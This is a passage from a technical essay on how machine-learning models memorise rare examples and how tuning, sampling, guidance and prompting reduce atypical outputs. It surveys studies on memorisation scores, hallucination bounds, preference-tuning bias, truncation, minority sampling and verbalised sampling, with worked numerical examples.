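where α is a kind's frequency and n is the number of training examples. Feldman works this out for 50,000 kinds, with the i-th most common kind having a frequency proportional to 1/i, and 50,000 training examples. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples come from kinds that appear once.

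With ten equally common classes, the best possible error is about 15%, because roughly 17% of new images are of kinds absent from the training set, and a guess among ten labels is wrong 90% of the time. A learner that also fails to fit the examples seen only once adds 0.47 × 17% × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, bringing its error to about 22%.

If few kinds of example have frequencies near 1/n, τ₁ is tiny and memorising barely helps. Memorising also helps only when the labels are hard to infer from other examples. When some labels are wrong, Feldman's argument still holds if the observed label is more likely to be right than any other, but the benefit shrinks as the gap between their probabilities narrows. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong.

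### Measuring memorisation

Feldman's memorisation score for training example i is the difference between two probabilities:

mem(i) = Pr(correct label for i, when i was in training) − Pr(correct label for i, when i was left out).

Measuring memorisation directly would require retraining a model many times for every example. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet. Each image was in the training data of about 1,400 networks and absent from about 600, so Feldman and Zhang could use the same networks to score every image.

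Suppose one image shows a square clock. Of the 1,400 networks trained on it, 1,386 (99%) label it correctly. Of the 600 networks not trained on it, 150 (25%) label it correctly. Its memorisation score is 0.99 − 0.25 = 0.74, with a standard error of about 0.02. For an ordinary round clock, the rates might be 99% with training on the image and 98% without, giving a score of 0.01. The networks almost always label both clocks correctly after training on them, but they usually mislabel the square clock if they haven't trained on that image.

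A tester can also use the score to identify missed examples, but has to look at both probabilities as well as the difference between them. If the networks get a third clock right 30% of the time when it is in the training set and 25% of the time when it isn't, the score is only 0.05, as low as for many typical images.

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had estimated memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when the same number of random images were removed. The gap is modest, perhaps because the memorised images included outliers and mislabelled ones.

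A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorised training image made a large difference to accuracy on one test image of the same class. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they found 1,015 such pairs involving 888 test images, 774 of which depended strongly on just one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

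Some of this benefit comes from the way people assembled the datasets. The strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, so the network was recognising a picture nearly identical to one it had trained on. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of those showed similar things in unrelated photographs. Anyone repeating the experiment should first remove near-duplicates across the training and test sets.

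As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features, and retrained only the last layer on subsets. This method found 38 images with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The memorised images were already close to others of their class in the network's features, as expected from neural collapse. Examining only the last layer can therefore miss memorisation.

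### Near-exact copies from generative models

Generative models can memorise whole training items, including some unusual ones, and reproduce them almost exactly. This is the main counterexample to the idea that models always reproduce typical items more reliably than atypical ones.

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested Google's Imagen on the 500 training images that looked least like the rest. It reproduced three of them (0.6%), each of which appeared only once in its training data. The same method found no copies from Stable Diffusion, even with 10,000 unusual images. When the researchers targeted 350,000 heavily duplicated images, Stable Diffusion returned about a hundred near-copies (0.03%). These rates come from different models, so they don't show that unusual images are easier to extract than duplicated ones.

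Language models reproduce text much more often when it is duplicated in their training data. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in training about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. If models reproduced sequences in proportion to their frequency, they would generate it only ten times as often. Larger models still show this pattern. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few famous books almost entirely, but not most of the books they tested.

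The effects of being unusual and being duplicated are easy to confuse because an unusual item can have many copies. For example, a strange photograph that appears 200 times in a training set is atypical of photographs but common in that dataset. To separate the two effects, a tester can choose ordinary and unusual items, with some of each appearing once and some appearing many times, and measure how often the model copies items from each of the four groups. Near-duplicates must count as appearances, since a resized copy still trains the model on nearly the same image.

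A perfect copy also doesn't show that the model can handle similar cases. If the model reproduces a photograph of a square clock, the tester should ask for a square clock showing a different time or seen from another angle.

### A rare feature tied to one category

*Do generative models learn rare generative factors?* (2025) tests whether models can apply a feature outside the one category where they saw it. In one of its training sets of handwritten digits, every 1 was green and every other digit was red. A matching balanced set had every digit in both colours. Other versions changed stroke thickness or shape, and a separate test used white Volkswagens and black Toyotas.

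The researchers trained a GAN, a variational autoencoder and a diffusion model on each set, without labels, and generated 1,000 images from each. Classifiers then identified the digit and the feature. After training on the skewed colours, the GAN made 87% of its 1s green, compared with 35% after balanced training. Only about 1% of its other digits were green. The diffusion model kept the feature in its original category in every digit test, and the variational autoencoder had the weakest tendency to do so.

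The study calls this memorisation, but the term doesn't mean that the models copied images. The training data contained no green 7s, so a model that matched it perfectly would never draw one. The experiment tests whether models produce combinations that are absent from the data, which is a stricter requirement than reproducing rare ones.

The test also overstates the certainty of the results, because it uses a sample size of 1,000 for each digit when only about 100 of the generated images show that digit. This inflates the test statistic about threefold. The colour result remains significant after correction, but smaller differences may not.

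Penalising very confident outputs from the GAN's discriminator for the first 80 of 200 passes through the data reduced the effect in some cases. These were also small, simple models trained from scratch, whereas the pretrained model that Güzelant and colleagues adapted did apply what it learned to new fractions. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare features can help a model generalise by combining them in new ways.

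### Facts seen only once

Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a language model that hasn't seen them in training has to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) link the rate of false answers about such facts to the share that appear exactly once in the training data. For example, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once.

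The argument starts with an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The probability that the next item will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. So if 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people mentioned once, about 20% of further statements should concern people absent from the data. A base model learns to state birthdays about as often as its training text does, but it has no information about the absent people, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each of them.

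In this argument, the model makes errors on facts it never saw. It may have no trouble recalling the facts it saw once, and their number is used only to estimate how many facts it never saw. Feldman's example relies on the same relation. In it, 17% of the training images are of kinds seen only once, and about 17% of new images are of kinds never seen in training.

For N training examples, the theorem states that with at least 99% probability

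error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the once-seen share, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures miscalibration. With s = 20%, δ = 0 and a million training examples, the guaranteed error rate is only 7.7%. With 100 million it is 18%. The simple version, "at least 20%", therefore needs a very large training set.

The theorem also makes several assumptions:

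- Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others.
- The training data contain no errors, and there is only one way to write each fact.
- The questions come from the same distribution as the training data.
- The model is calibrated, in the limited sense that it gives answers above a certain probability about as often as the training data contain them.

Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors if the data contain mistakes or state facts in several ways. Their result applies mainly to base models because it assumes the model is calibrated. A model that replied "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question would avoid the errors, but it would no longer match the training text. Kalai and colleagues also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less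 so afterwards.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the earlier paper by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, found no statistical reason for base models to make errors about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, such as references to books and articles. Models have often invented references, so something other than statistics must contribute to those errors.

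*Innovation* (2026) uses the probability a model gives to statements absent from its training data to derive a lower bound on the probability it gives to false statements. The bound holds whether or not the model is calibrated. If at most one unseen statement in a thousand is expected to be true, and the model cannot tell which are more likely to be true, there is a chance of at least 95% that at least 98% of the probability it gives to unseen statements goes to false ones.

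In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relation by varying how often facts about films appeared in training. In very simple models that predict each word from the one before, the rate of false statements rose from almost 0% to about 50% as the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%. That is half the slope predicted by the simple version of the relation, which is possible because these models were also miscalibrated.

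They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. With a once-seen share of about 28%, repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training reduced T5-Small's false statements by roughly 40%, without making it worse at recalling facts when prompted. In two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%.

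This remedy has a drawback for anyone who needs atypical outputs, because the model makes fewer errors partly by producing such outputs less often. Miao and Kearns think the remedy works by moving probability towards statements the model has learned with confidence, and they warn that it may favour the repeated facts.

### Confidence on atypical inputs

A model can be well calibrated on average but overconfident on atypical inputs. Suppose its confidence is 90% on each of 1,000 inputs, and it is right on 92% of the 900 typical ones and 72% of the 100 atypical ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but its confidence is 18 points too high on the atypical inputs.

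In 2023, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that image classifiers and language models used as classifiers were less accurate and more overconfident on atypical inputs, and that adjusting the confidence for how atypical an input was improved calibration. Those models are now old. In the simple models of Miao and Kearns, miscalibration rose with the share of facts seen only once, though their measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Neither result shows how large the problem is in a current model, so a tester should plot confidence against accuracy separately for common and rare inputs.

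Confidence on training examples is especially misleading. In Carlini and colleagues' study, models were highly confident about shirts that looked like dresses because they had memorised those examples, so their confidence is little evidence of how well they would classify other unusual shirts.

### What compression removes first

Compression removes some of a model's weights or stores them with less precision, so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. Feldman and Zhang predicted that anything that limits memorisation, including compression, would do the most damage to under-represented groups, but they did not test it.

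In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues removed a large share of the weights from image classifiers. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the smaller networks gave different labels from the originals on a small set of images, many of them atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. A follow-up in 2020 found that removing weights also hurt performance more for under-represented groups in photographs of faces.

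Related evidence comes from training with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single example can affect the model much. Feldman cites results in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on house numbers. The loss was larger on the more varied dataset, as his theory would suggest, although the house numbers are also harder to read.

The evidence for recent language models is less direct. Qianli Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that storing weights with less precision usually reduced recall of facts, especially in smaller models, though it occasionally improved recall. That doesn't establish that the rarest facts are lost first.

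Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, studied how best to store facts that have no pattern when memory is limited. Even with perfect data and optimal training, the best strategy was to give high confidence to some false statements as well as the true ones, rather than to forget or abstain. A compressed model may therefore answer questions about rare facts it has lost as confidently as it did before compression, so testers have to check its answers against the truth.

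## Which stage favours typical outputs, and how to correct it

A model that learned its rare examples well may still hardly ever produce them. Preference tuning, the sampling settings and the wording of the prompt can each shift probability towards typical outputs. A tester can find out which is responsible by changing them one at a time.

Suppose 5% of the stories in a reference collection have an animal narrator, and the tester draws 10,000 stories under each of four conditions. These numbers are invented.

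| Model and settings | Prompt | Animal narrators |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain sampling | Many different openings | 480 |
| Tuned model, plain sampling | A request for a story | 100 |
| Tuned model, default settings | The same request | 40 |
| Tuned model, default settings | A request for five varied stories | 150 |

Plain sampling means drawing each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. The base model's count is within chance variation of the expected 500, so the training data did not cause the shortfall. Tuning cut the rate to about a fifth of its original level, the default settings then cut it by more than half, and a different prompt recovered part of the loss. If the base model had produced only 100 such stories, the tester would first check whether it had learned them at all.

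Many companies don't release their base models, and some fix the sampling settings. In that case, a tester can still vary the prompt but can't tell whether tuning or sampling caused the shortage of atypical outputs.

### Comparing the base model with the tuned one

A base model continues text instead of following instructions, so the tester has to write several openings that the desired output might plausibly follow. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, followed two small open language models from 2024, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, through each stage of tuning. They set 15 tasks that called for a random choice, such as a digit or the roll of a die. For each task they wrote 100 lead-ins, some playful and some formal, and collected 2,000 answers to each.

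The base models' answers depended heavily on the lead-in. When asked to pick a digit, they showed a clear peak at 7 with one lead-in and favoured 1 with another. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, removed almost all of this dependence. Afterwards, the answers closely followed a distribution that the base model had already produced for one of the lead-ins. Preference tuning then concentrated the answers further on that distribution's most common options.

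Samanta and colleagues picked the matching lead-in because it was the closest of 100, so some resemblance was inevitable. The pattern was also less clear when the model had to choose among 500 numbers. But the loss of sensitivity to wording doesn't depend on how they picked the lead-in, and it means that a base model tested with a single lead-in could look as narrow as its tuned version.

Other models lose variety at other stages. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a study by Karouzos and colleagues in which some model families lost the most variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during preference tuning. If the developer has released a copy of the model from each stage, the tester should run the same count on all of them.

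Sometimes the cause is a particular set of examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) mentions that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its tuning data. The developer can fix a fault like that by removing or rebalancing the stories.

### What preference tuning aims for

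Preference tuning often relies on a reward model, a network that learns to predict which outputs people prefer and gives each output y a score r(y). Developers want the tuned model, π, to earn high scores without moving too far from the model they started with, π_ref. For a given prompt, they maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets how heavily that movement counts. Since the probabilities must sum to one, we add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

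r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β − λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this is the only maximum and that the tuned model gives every option some probability if π_ref does. In theory, tuning under this penalty never removes an atypical output completely, but it can make one extremely rare. With β = 0.1, if one output scores one point lower than another, tuning cuts its probability relative to the other by a factor of about 22,000.

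According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising the average reward pushes the model towards a few outputs, and the KL penalty only opposes this. The paper proposes dividing each output's reward by the probability the model currently gives that output, so that the model learns to produce outputs in proportion to their rewards.

The formula also implies that when two outputs have the same reward, tuning leaves their relative frequency as it was in π_ref. A reward model that scored all good stories equally would therefore leave the balance between human and animal narrators unchanged.

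### Raters who prefer familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) argues that the rewards are not equal, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. It models the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + ε.

Here r_true is the real usefulness of the output, and α measures how strongly raters favour text that the base model finds probable. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it disappears when the probabilities are made to sum to one. Putting this reward into the solution above gives

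π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β).

Suppose three equally good answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the base model, and the exponent is 6.7. Raising each probability to that power and rescaling leaves the first answer with about 97%, the second with 3% and the third with 0.2%. This happens even though nobody judged the first answer better and the reward model accurately predicts what raters prefer.

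To test whether raters have this bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how probable each response was under two large base models. Raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the more probable responses. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, both ±0.07.

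Two responses can be equally correct and still differ in quality. A base model probably assigns a higher likelihood to a clear, grammatical answer than to a clumsy one, and raters have good reason to prefer the clear one. Some of the measured α may therefore reflect raters' preference for better writing rather than for familiar text.

The exponent of 6.7 is only illustrative. It combines the estimated α of 0.57 with an assumed β of 0.1. The researchers also fitted α to the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-token answer, such as a digit, but for a 100-token answer the same α gives an exponent of only about 1.06. Even that can matter, because long answers can differ greatly in total log-likelihood. If one of two 100-token answers averages half a unit more per token, the bias multiplies its advantage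 by about 17.

A tester with access to both models' probabilities can check for this bias by taking several equally good short answers and plotting each one's log-probability under the tuned model against its log-probability under the base model. According to the formula, the points should lie on a line with slope 1 + α/β. A slope near 1 means tuning has kept the balance among those answers, and a steeper slope means it has favoured the typical ones. If the points don't form a line, something other than typicality is affecting the rewards.

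A developer could raise β. With α = 0.57, an increase from 0.1 to 1 would reduce the exponent from 6.7 to 1.57, but also weaken the effect of real differences in quality. Subtracting an estimate of the typicality term from the reward would avoid that side effect, provided the estimate doesn't include a preference for good writing.

### Image models with one favourite style

Image models can lose variety in a similar way. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined tuning with the reward model HPS-v2.1, which tends to favour smooth, glossy pictures. In one example, the prompt asked for a minimalist image, but the reward model gave a high score to an oily, overworked one that a person scored low. Adding a word such as "realistic" to the prompt lowered the reward for such a picture.

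Chen and colleagues used this observation to correct the reward. They first kept the image generator fixed and trained a small shift in how the reward model represents the prompt, then tuned the generator on rewards computed with that shift. They report that this produced more variety and better agreement with human preferences than existing methods.

The same team designed the test of variety, which has 3,200 prompts split equally among requests for particular identities, styles, layouts and tones. Because these prompts name the requested attribute, a model could pass the test and still return the same glossy style whenever a prompt doesn't specify a style.

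### Temperature and truncation

If the tuned model produces enough rare outputs under plain sampling but not in ordinary use, the sampling settings are the likely cause. The most familiar setting is temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. With T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1.

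An exponent of 6.7 has the same effect on a one-token answer as a temperature of 0.15. Sampling at a temperature of 6.7 would restore the original balance among the three answers, but it would also raise the probability of every wrong token. Suppose the vocabulary contains 50,000 wrong tokens, each with a probability of one in a billion. Together they appear about once in 20,000 draws, but at a temperature of 6.7 they would make up 99.9% of the output.

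Truncation keeps such tokens out. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, starts with the most probable token and adds the next most probable ones until their total probability reaches p. With p = 0.8, the three answers above have probabilities of 0.625, 0.375 and zero. A low temperature makes rare outputs rarer, but truncation can eliminate them, so if an output appears a few times under plain sampling but never under the settings being tested, that is a sign of truncation.

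The effect of truncation builds up over a long text. If truncation removes 5% of the probability at every step, a 200-token text sampled without it has about a 1 in 28,500 chance of containing none of the tokens that truncation would remove. Some of those tokens are mistakes, while others are the unexpected words that make a text atypical. The tester should therefore sample texts with and without truncation and have people check whether the additional variety without truncation is valid.

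Min-p sampling is a compromise between keeping atypical tokens and removing errors. It keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction, such as a tenth, of the most probable token's. The threshold falls when many tokens are about equally plausible, keeping more of them, and rises when one token is almost certain, removing the errors.

### Locally typical sampling

In 2022, Clara Meister and colleagues proposed a truncation method based on the typical set. At each step, the program does the following:

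1. Compute the entropy H of the next-token distribution.
2. For each token, find the distance between −log p and H.
3. Keep the tokens with the smallest distances until their total probability reaches a chosen level τ.
4. Rescale the probabilities of those tokens and draw one.

Locally typical sampling can exclude the most probable token. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.4 and each of 60 others has 0.01. The entropy, which is the average information per token, is 4.5 bits. The common token carries 1.3 bits and the others carry 6.6 bits each, so the others are closer to the average. With τ = 0.5, locally typical sampling keeps 50 of the rarer tokens and drops the common one. Top-p sampling with p = 0.5 keeps the common token and ten of the others.

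Meister and colleagues reasoned that people tend to choose words that carry about as much information as a listener expects. In their tests on summaries and stories, their truncation method matched others in quality and produced fewer repetitive loops. The tests used language models from 2022 or earlier, and looping is less of a problem now.

Choosing a typical token at each step doesn't guarantee a typical sequence. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the entropy is 0.971 bits. The information content of heads is 0.737 bits, which is closer to the entropy than the 1.322 bits for tails. With τ = 0.5, the program therefore keeps only heads and prints a hundred in a row, as greedy decoding would. A higher τ avoids this, but the method still removes tokens whose information content is far from the average, including some that an atypical output would need.

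### Guidance

Diffusion models usually need guidance to follow a request closely. In classifier guidance, a separate classifier estimates at each step how likely the noisy image is to belong to the requested class, and the sampler moves towards images about which the classifier is more confident. Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026), in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, write the target distribution as

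p_guided(x | y) ∝ p(x | y) p(y | x)^s,

where x is the image, y is the requested class and s is the strength of guidance.

Suppose 5% of a model's clocks are square, and the classifier gives "clock" a probability of 0.99 for round ones and 0.70 for square ones. With s = 10, guidance multiplies the odds of a round clock by (0.99/0.70)^10, or about 32. The share of square clocks falls to roughly 0.2%, even though the classifier would label them all correctly. Actual samplers follow this formula only approximately.

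Many text-to-image models use classifier-free guidance instead. It compares the model's own predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference, which can similarly concentrate the outputs. To check for this, the tester can generate images from the same starting noise at several guidance strengths. If precision rises with strength while coverage or the number of square clocks falls, guidance is the cause. The simplest remedy is to lower the strength, though the images may then follow the prompt less closely.

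Singh and colleagues reverse the classifier's push so that the sampler moves towards images the classifier is less confident about. A second push, towards the model's current estimate of the finished image, keeps the results realistic. Strengthening the reversed push increased recall but made the images less realistic, and strengthening the second push had the opposite effect.

### Making a diffusion model produce rare images

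Minority sampling changes how a trained diffusion model draws samples so that it produces more images from sparse regions of the distribution. The obvious approach is to raise the temperature. At each step, the model estimates the direction in which the density rises fastest, and dividing that estimate by a temperature above 1 weakens the pull towards dense regions.

Kim and Ye (2025) prove in *Boost-and-Skip* that flattening the noisy distribution at each sampling step doesn't generally produce the flattened data distribution. Suppose the data follow a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1, the added noise has variance 100 and the temperature is 2. Flattening the data first doubles their variance to 2, and adding the noise then gives 102. Adding the noise first gives 101, and flattening then doubles it to 202. At each step the sampler uses the pull that suits the second distribution,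 but only the first leads back to the flattened data.

Weakening the pull also makes the network's estimates worse, because it leaves the partly denoised images noisier than any the network was trained on at that stage. The errors then carry over to later steps. Um and colleagues saw this after only slight changes in temperature.

Their own method makes two changes. It starts from noise with a larger variance than usual, which is the boost, and it skips some of the earliest denoising steps. The boost does little without the skip, because an ordinary sampler forgets nearly everything about its starting point. For data with a variance of 1, the variance of the output is

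1 + a²(γ² − 1),

where γ² is the variance of the starting noise and a is the fraction of the original signal that remains at the starting step. With γ² = 4, an ordinary start at a = 0.005 raises the output's variance by less than 0.01%. Skipping ahead to a = 0.3 raises it by 27%. The fresh noise that the sampler adds at each later step gradually corrects the excess from the boost. Samplers that add no fresh noise lack this correction, so the method may fail with them.

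Um and colleagues used small ImageNet pictures to compare generated images with the real images farthest from their nearest neighbours. The distances below measure how much the two sets differ in their average features and in how those features vary, so a lower value means a closer match to the rare real images.

| Method | Distance to rare images | Precision | Recall | Seconds per image | Memory per image |
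|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sampling | 18.37 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 86 MB |
| Higher temperature | 16.19 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 86 MB |
| Boost-and-Skip | 12.68 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 86 MB |
| Earlier guided method | 11.24 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 2.80 | 387 MB |

Boost-and-Skip gets most of the guided method's improvement without its extra time and memory. Its main drawback is lower fidelity. On photographs of bedrooms, precision fell from 0.89 to 0.78. It also needs careful tuning. In one series of tests, the distance fell from 74 to 24 as the variance of the starting noise rose from 1 to 4, then jumped to 219 at a variance of 9.

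Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, object that such methods produce images that are rare for the generator but may not be rare in the world. A dog on a plain white background could be unusual in one training set and ordinary elsewhere. They judge rarity with DINOv2, an image encoder trained on 142 million pictures, which they class as a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Their method, JEPA guidance, measures how much the encoder's output changes when the image changes slightly. This change tends to be larger where the encoder's training data were dense, so the sampler moves towards images for which it is smaller.

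Calculating this response exactly would take too long, so Park and Um use only its ten or so largest components and apply the guidance at intervals. They still list the extra computation as a limitation. They start the guidance only once the image has begun to take shape, because the encoder works poorly on the blurry early estimates.

Park and Um used the real images with the lowest encoder scores as their rare set. On larger ImageNet pictures, JEPA guidance reduced the distance to that set from 26.44 to 18.33 and raised recall from 0.51 to 0.68, while precision fell from 0.95 to 0.92. This comparison is bound to favour JEPA guidance, because the method optimises the same score that was used to choose the rare images. Boost-and-Skip did worse than standard sampling in this test, with a distance of 32.01. In its own evaluation, on ImageNet pictures of the same size, it had reduced the distance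 from 13.22 to 10.04. Whether Boost-and-Skip helps therefore depends on how the tester defines rarity.

A more neutral test is whether the images are useful for another task. Both teams added generated faces to the training data of a classifier that recognises 40 attributes. Its recall was 0.710 with real faces only and 0.711 with 50,000 ordinary generated faces added. It rose to 0.723 with 50,000 faces from Boost-and-Skip and to 0.731 with 30,000 from JEPA guidance. These gains are small, but larger than the 0.001 gain from ordinary generated faces.

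These methods deliberately produce more rare images than standard sampling does, but they don't automatically produce them at the right rate. A tester who wants the reference distribution has to adjust a method's strength until the counts match.

### Asking for several answers at once

Users can change the prompt without access to the model's probabilities or weights. A drawn dial helped several image models show unusual times, and language models can respond to much simpler changes. In one, described in *Verbalized Sampling*, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of a single joke.

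The idea is that even if a model always gives its most probable response, that response depends on the kind of request. Asked for one joke, the model gives the single most probable joke, but asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it should give a varied list. The researchers tested this on about ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored variety from 0 to 100 by how much the texts differed in meaning.

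| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list of five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Asking the model for a list of texts with their probabilities increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one text at a time. Asking for a list without probabilities gave 59% to 89% of that improvement. People's ratings of jokes showed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 4 for how different two jokes were, pairs scored 1.83 when the model wrote one joke at a time, 2.93 with a list, and 3.01 with a list and probabilities.

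The user can also ask for responses with probabilities below some threshold, and lower thresholds gave more variety. However, the model generates these probabilities as part of its text, so it may not actually write a story it labels 5% in 5% of cases.

The basic version lowered quality somewhat, particularly for smaller models, and very long lists lowered it further. The larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as the smaller ones, but the method recovered only about two-thirds of the base model's variety in the researchers' comparison.

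The most informative test compared the outputs with human behaviour, because more varied outputs are not always more accurate. The models played people in conversations where someone tried to persuade them to donate up to two dollars to a charity. Verbalised sampling brought the donation amounts closer to the human distribution than ordinary prompting did, especially for larger models. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model trained on the human dialogues. But the simulated donors' language remained more complex than real people's.

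Each request is also independent of the others, so even a varied list can resemble the list from the next request. Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied this problem in the names of fictional characters, using 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. Under ordinary prompting, two randomly chosen characters from the same model had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. When the most common names were banned, the models repeated other names instead, and the share of names that real people have fell by more than half.

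In their alternative, the model writes the story with placeholders and then proposes several sets of names with probabilities. A program gives less weight to names that the model uses often or has already used in the current batch, then picks a set. This reduced repetition to 0.4%. It cut repetition by 89% without the program's record of earlier names and by 95% with it, so most of the gain didn't depend on the record. The method works for names because a program can easily extract and count them, which would be much harder with plots.

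### The same answers from different models

If many models favour the same outputs, switching models won't restore the missing variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. It counts two answers as converged when their similarity score is above 0.8, and uses answers to unrelated prompts for comparison.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think this comparison is too easy. Two poems about the sea will resemble each other more than a poem and a recipe, even if the poems share no ideas. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. The original paper's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so the shared prompt explains much of the similarity but not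 all. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

Samanta and colleagues found that one of OLMo 2's distributions from before any tuning predicted how Tulu 3 would answer after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers treat the two models as independent, but the same institute produced both and tuned them on closely related data, so the similarity between them is weak evidence about models from unrelated developers.

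Models also tend to favour different names in fiction, such as Elara for Google's Gemma models, so one model's repetition doesn't always match another's. To measure sameness across models, a tester should compare pairs of answers from different models with pairs from different people who received the same prompt. People also repeat one another, so only similarity beyond that level is a fault of the models.

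### Models that vary too much

A model can also be more varied than its reference distribution. Skobelev and colleagues measure this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same:

C = Σ p(y)².

For the three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, C is 0.38 and the effective number of answers is 1/C, or about 2.6. Applying the exponent of 6.7 reduces the effective number to 1.07. Dividing the model's C by the reference distribution's C gives a ratio that is above 1 when the model's outputs repeat too often and below 1 when they vary too much.

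They had two small open Gemma models and two small open Qwen models answer questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the four models repeated themselves too much, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth was close to the human level. For programming problems, they compared the structure of programs instead of looking for exact matches, and the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models varied their programs too little, and both Qwen models varied them too much.

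Supervised fine-tuning on human answers corrected both errors. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, every model's median ratio was within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. The programming ratios also moved towards 1, whether they had started above or below it. Fine-tuning on less data could increase the error. On one survey, the ratio for the model that had started near the human level rose to 2.2 before it recovered.

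This seems to conflict with Samanta and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning was the stage that destroyed variety. The difference is probably in the data. Skobelev and colleagues trained on many people's answers to the same questions, so the examples showed how much people vary. Tuning data for a general assistant typically contains only one or a few good replies to each prompt, so training a model to imitate them does little to preserve alternatives.

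Skobelev and colleagues also prove that

|C(reference) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(reference ‖ model),

with the divergence in natural logarithms. Supervised training reduces this divergence, so a model that fits the reference closely enough must have nearly the right collision probability. A divergence of 0.01 limits the gap to 0.1. For preference tuning the result offers no such assurance, because a higher reward doesn't have to bring the model closer to the reference.

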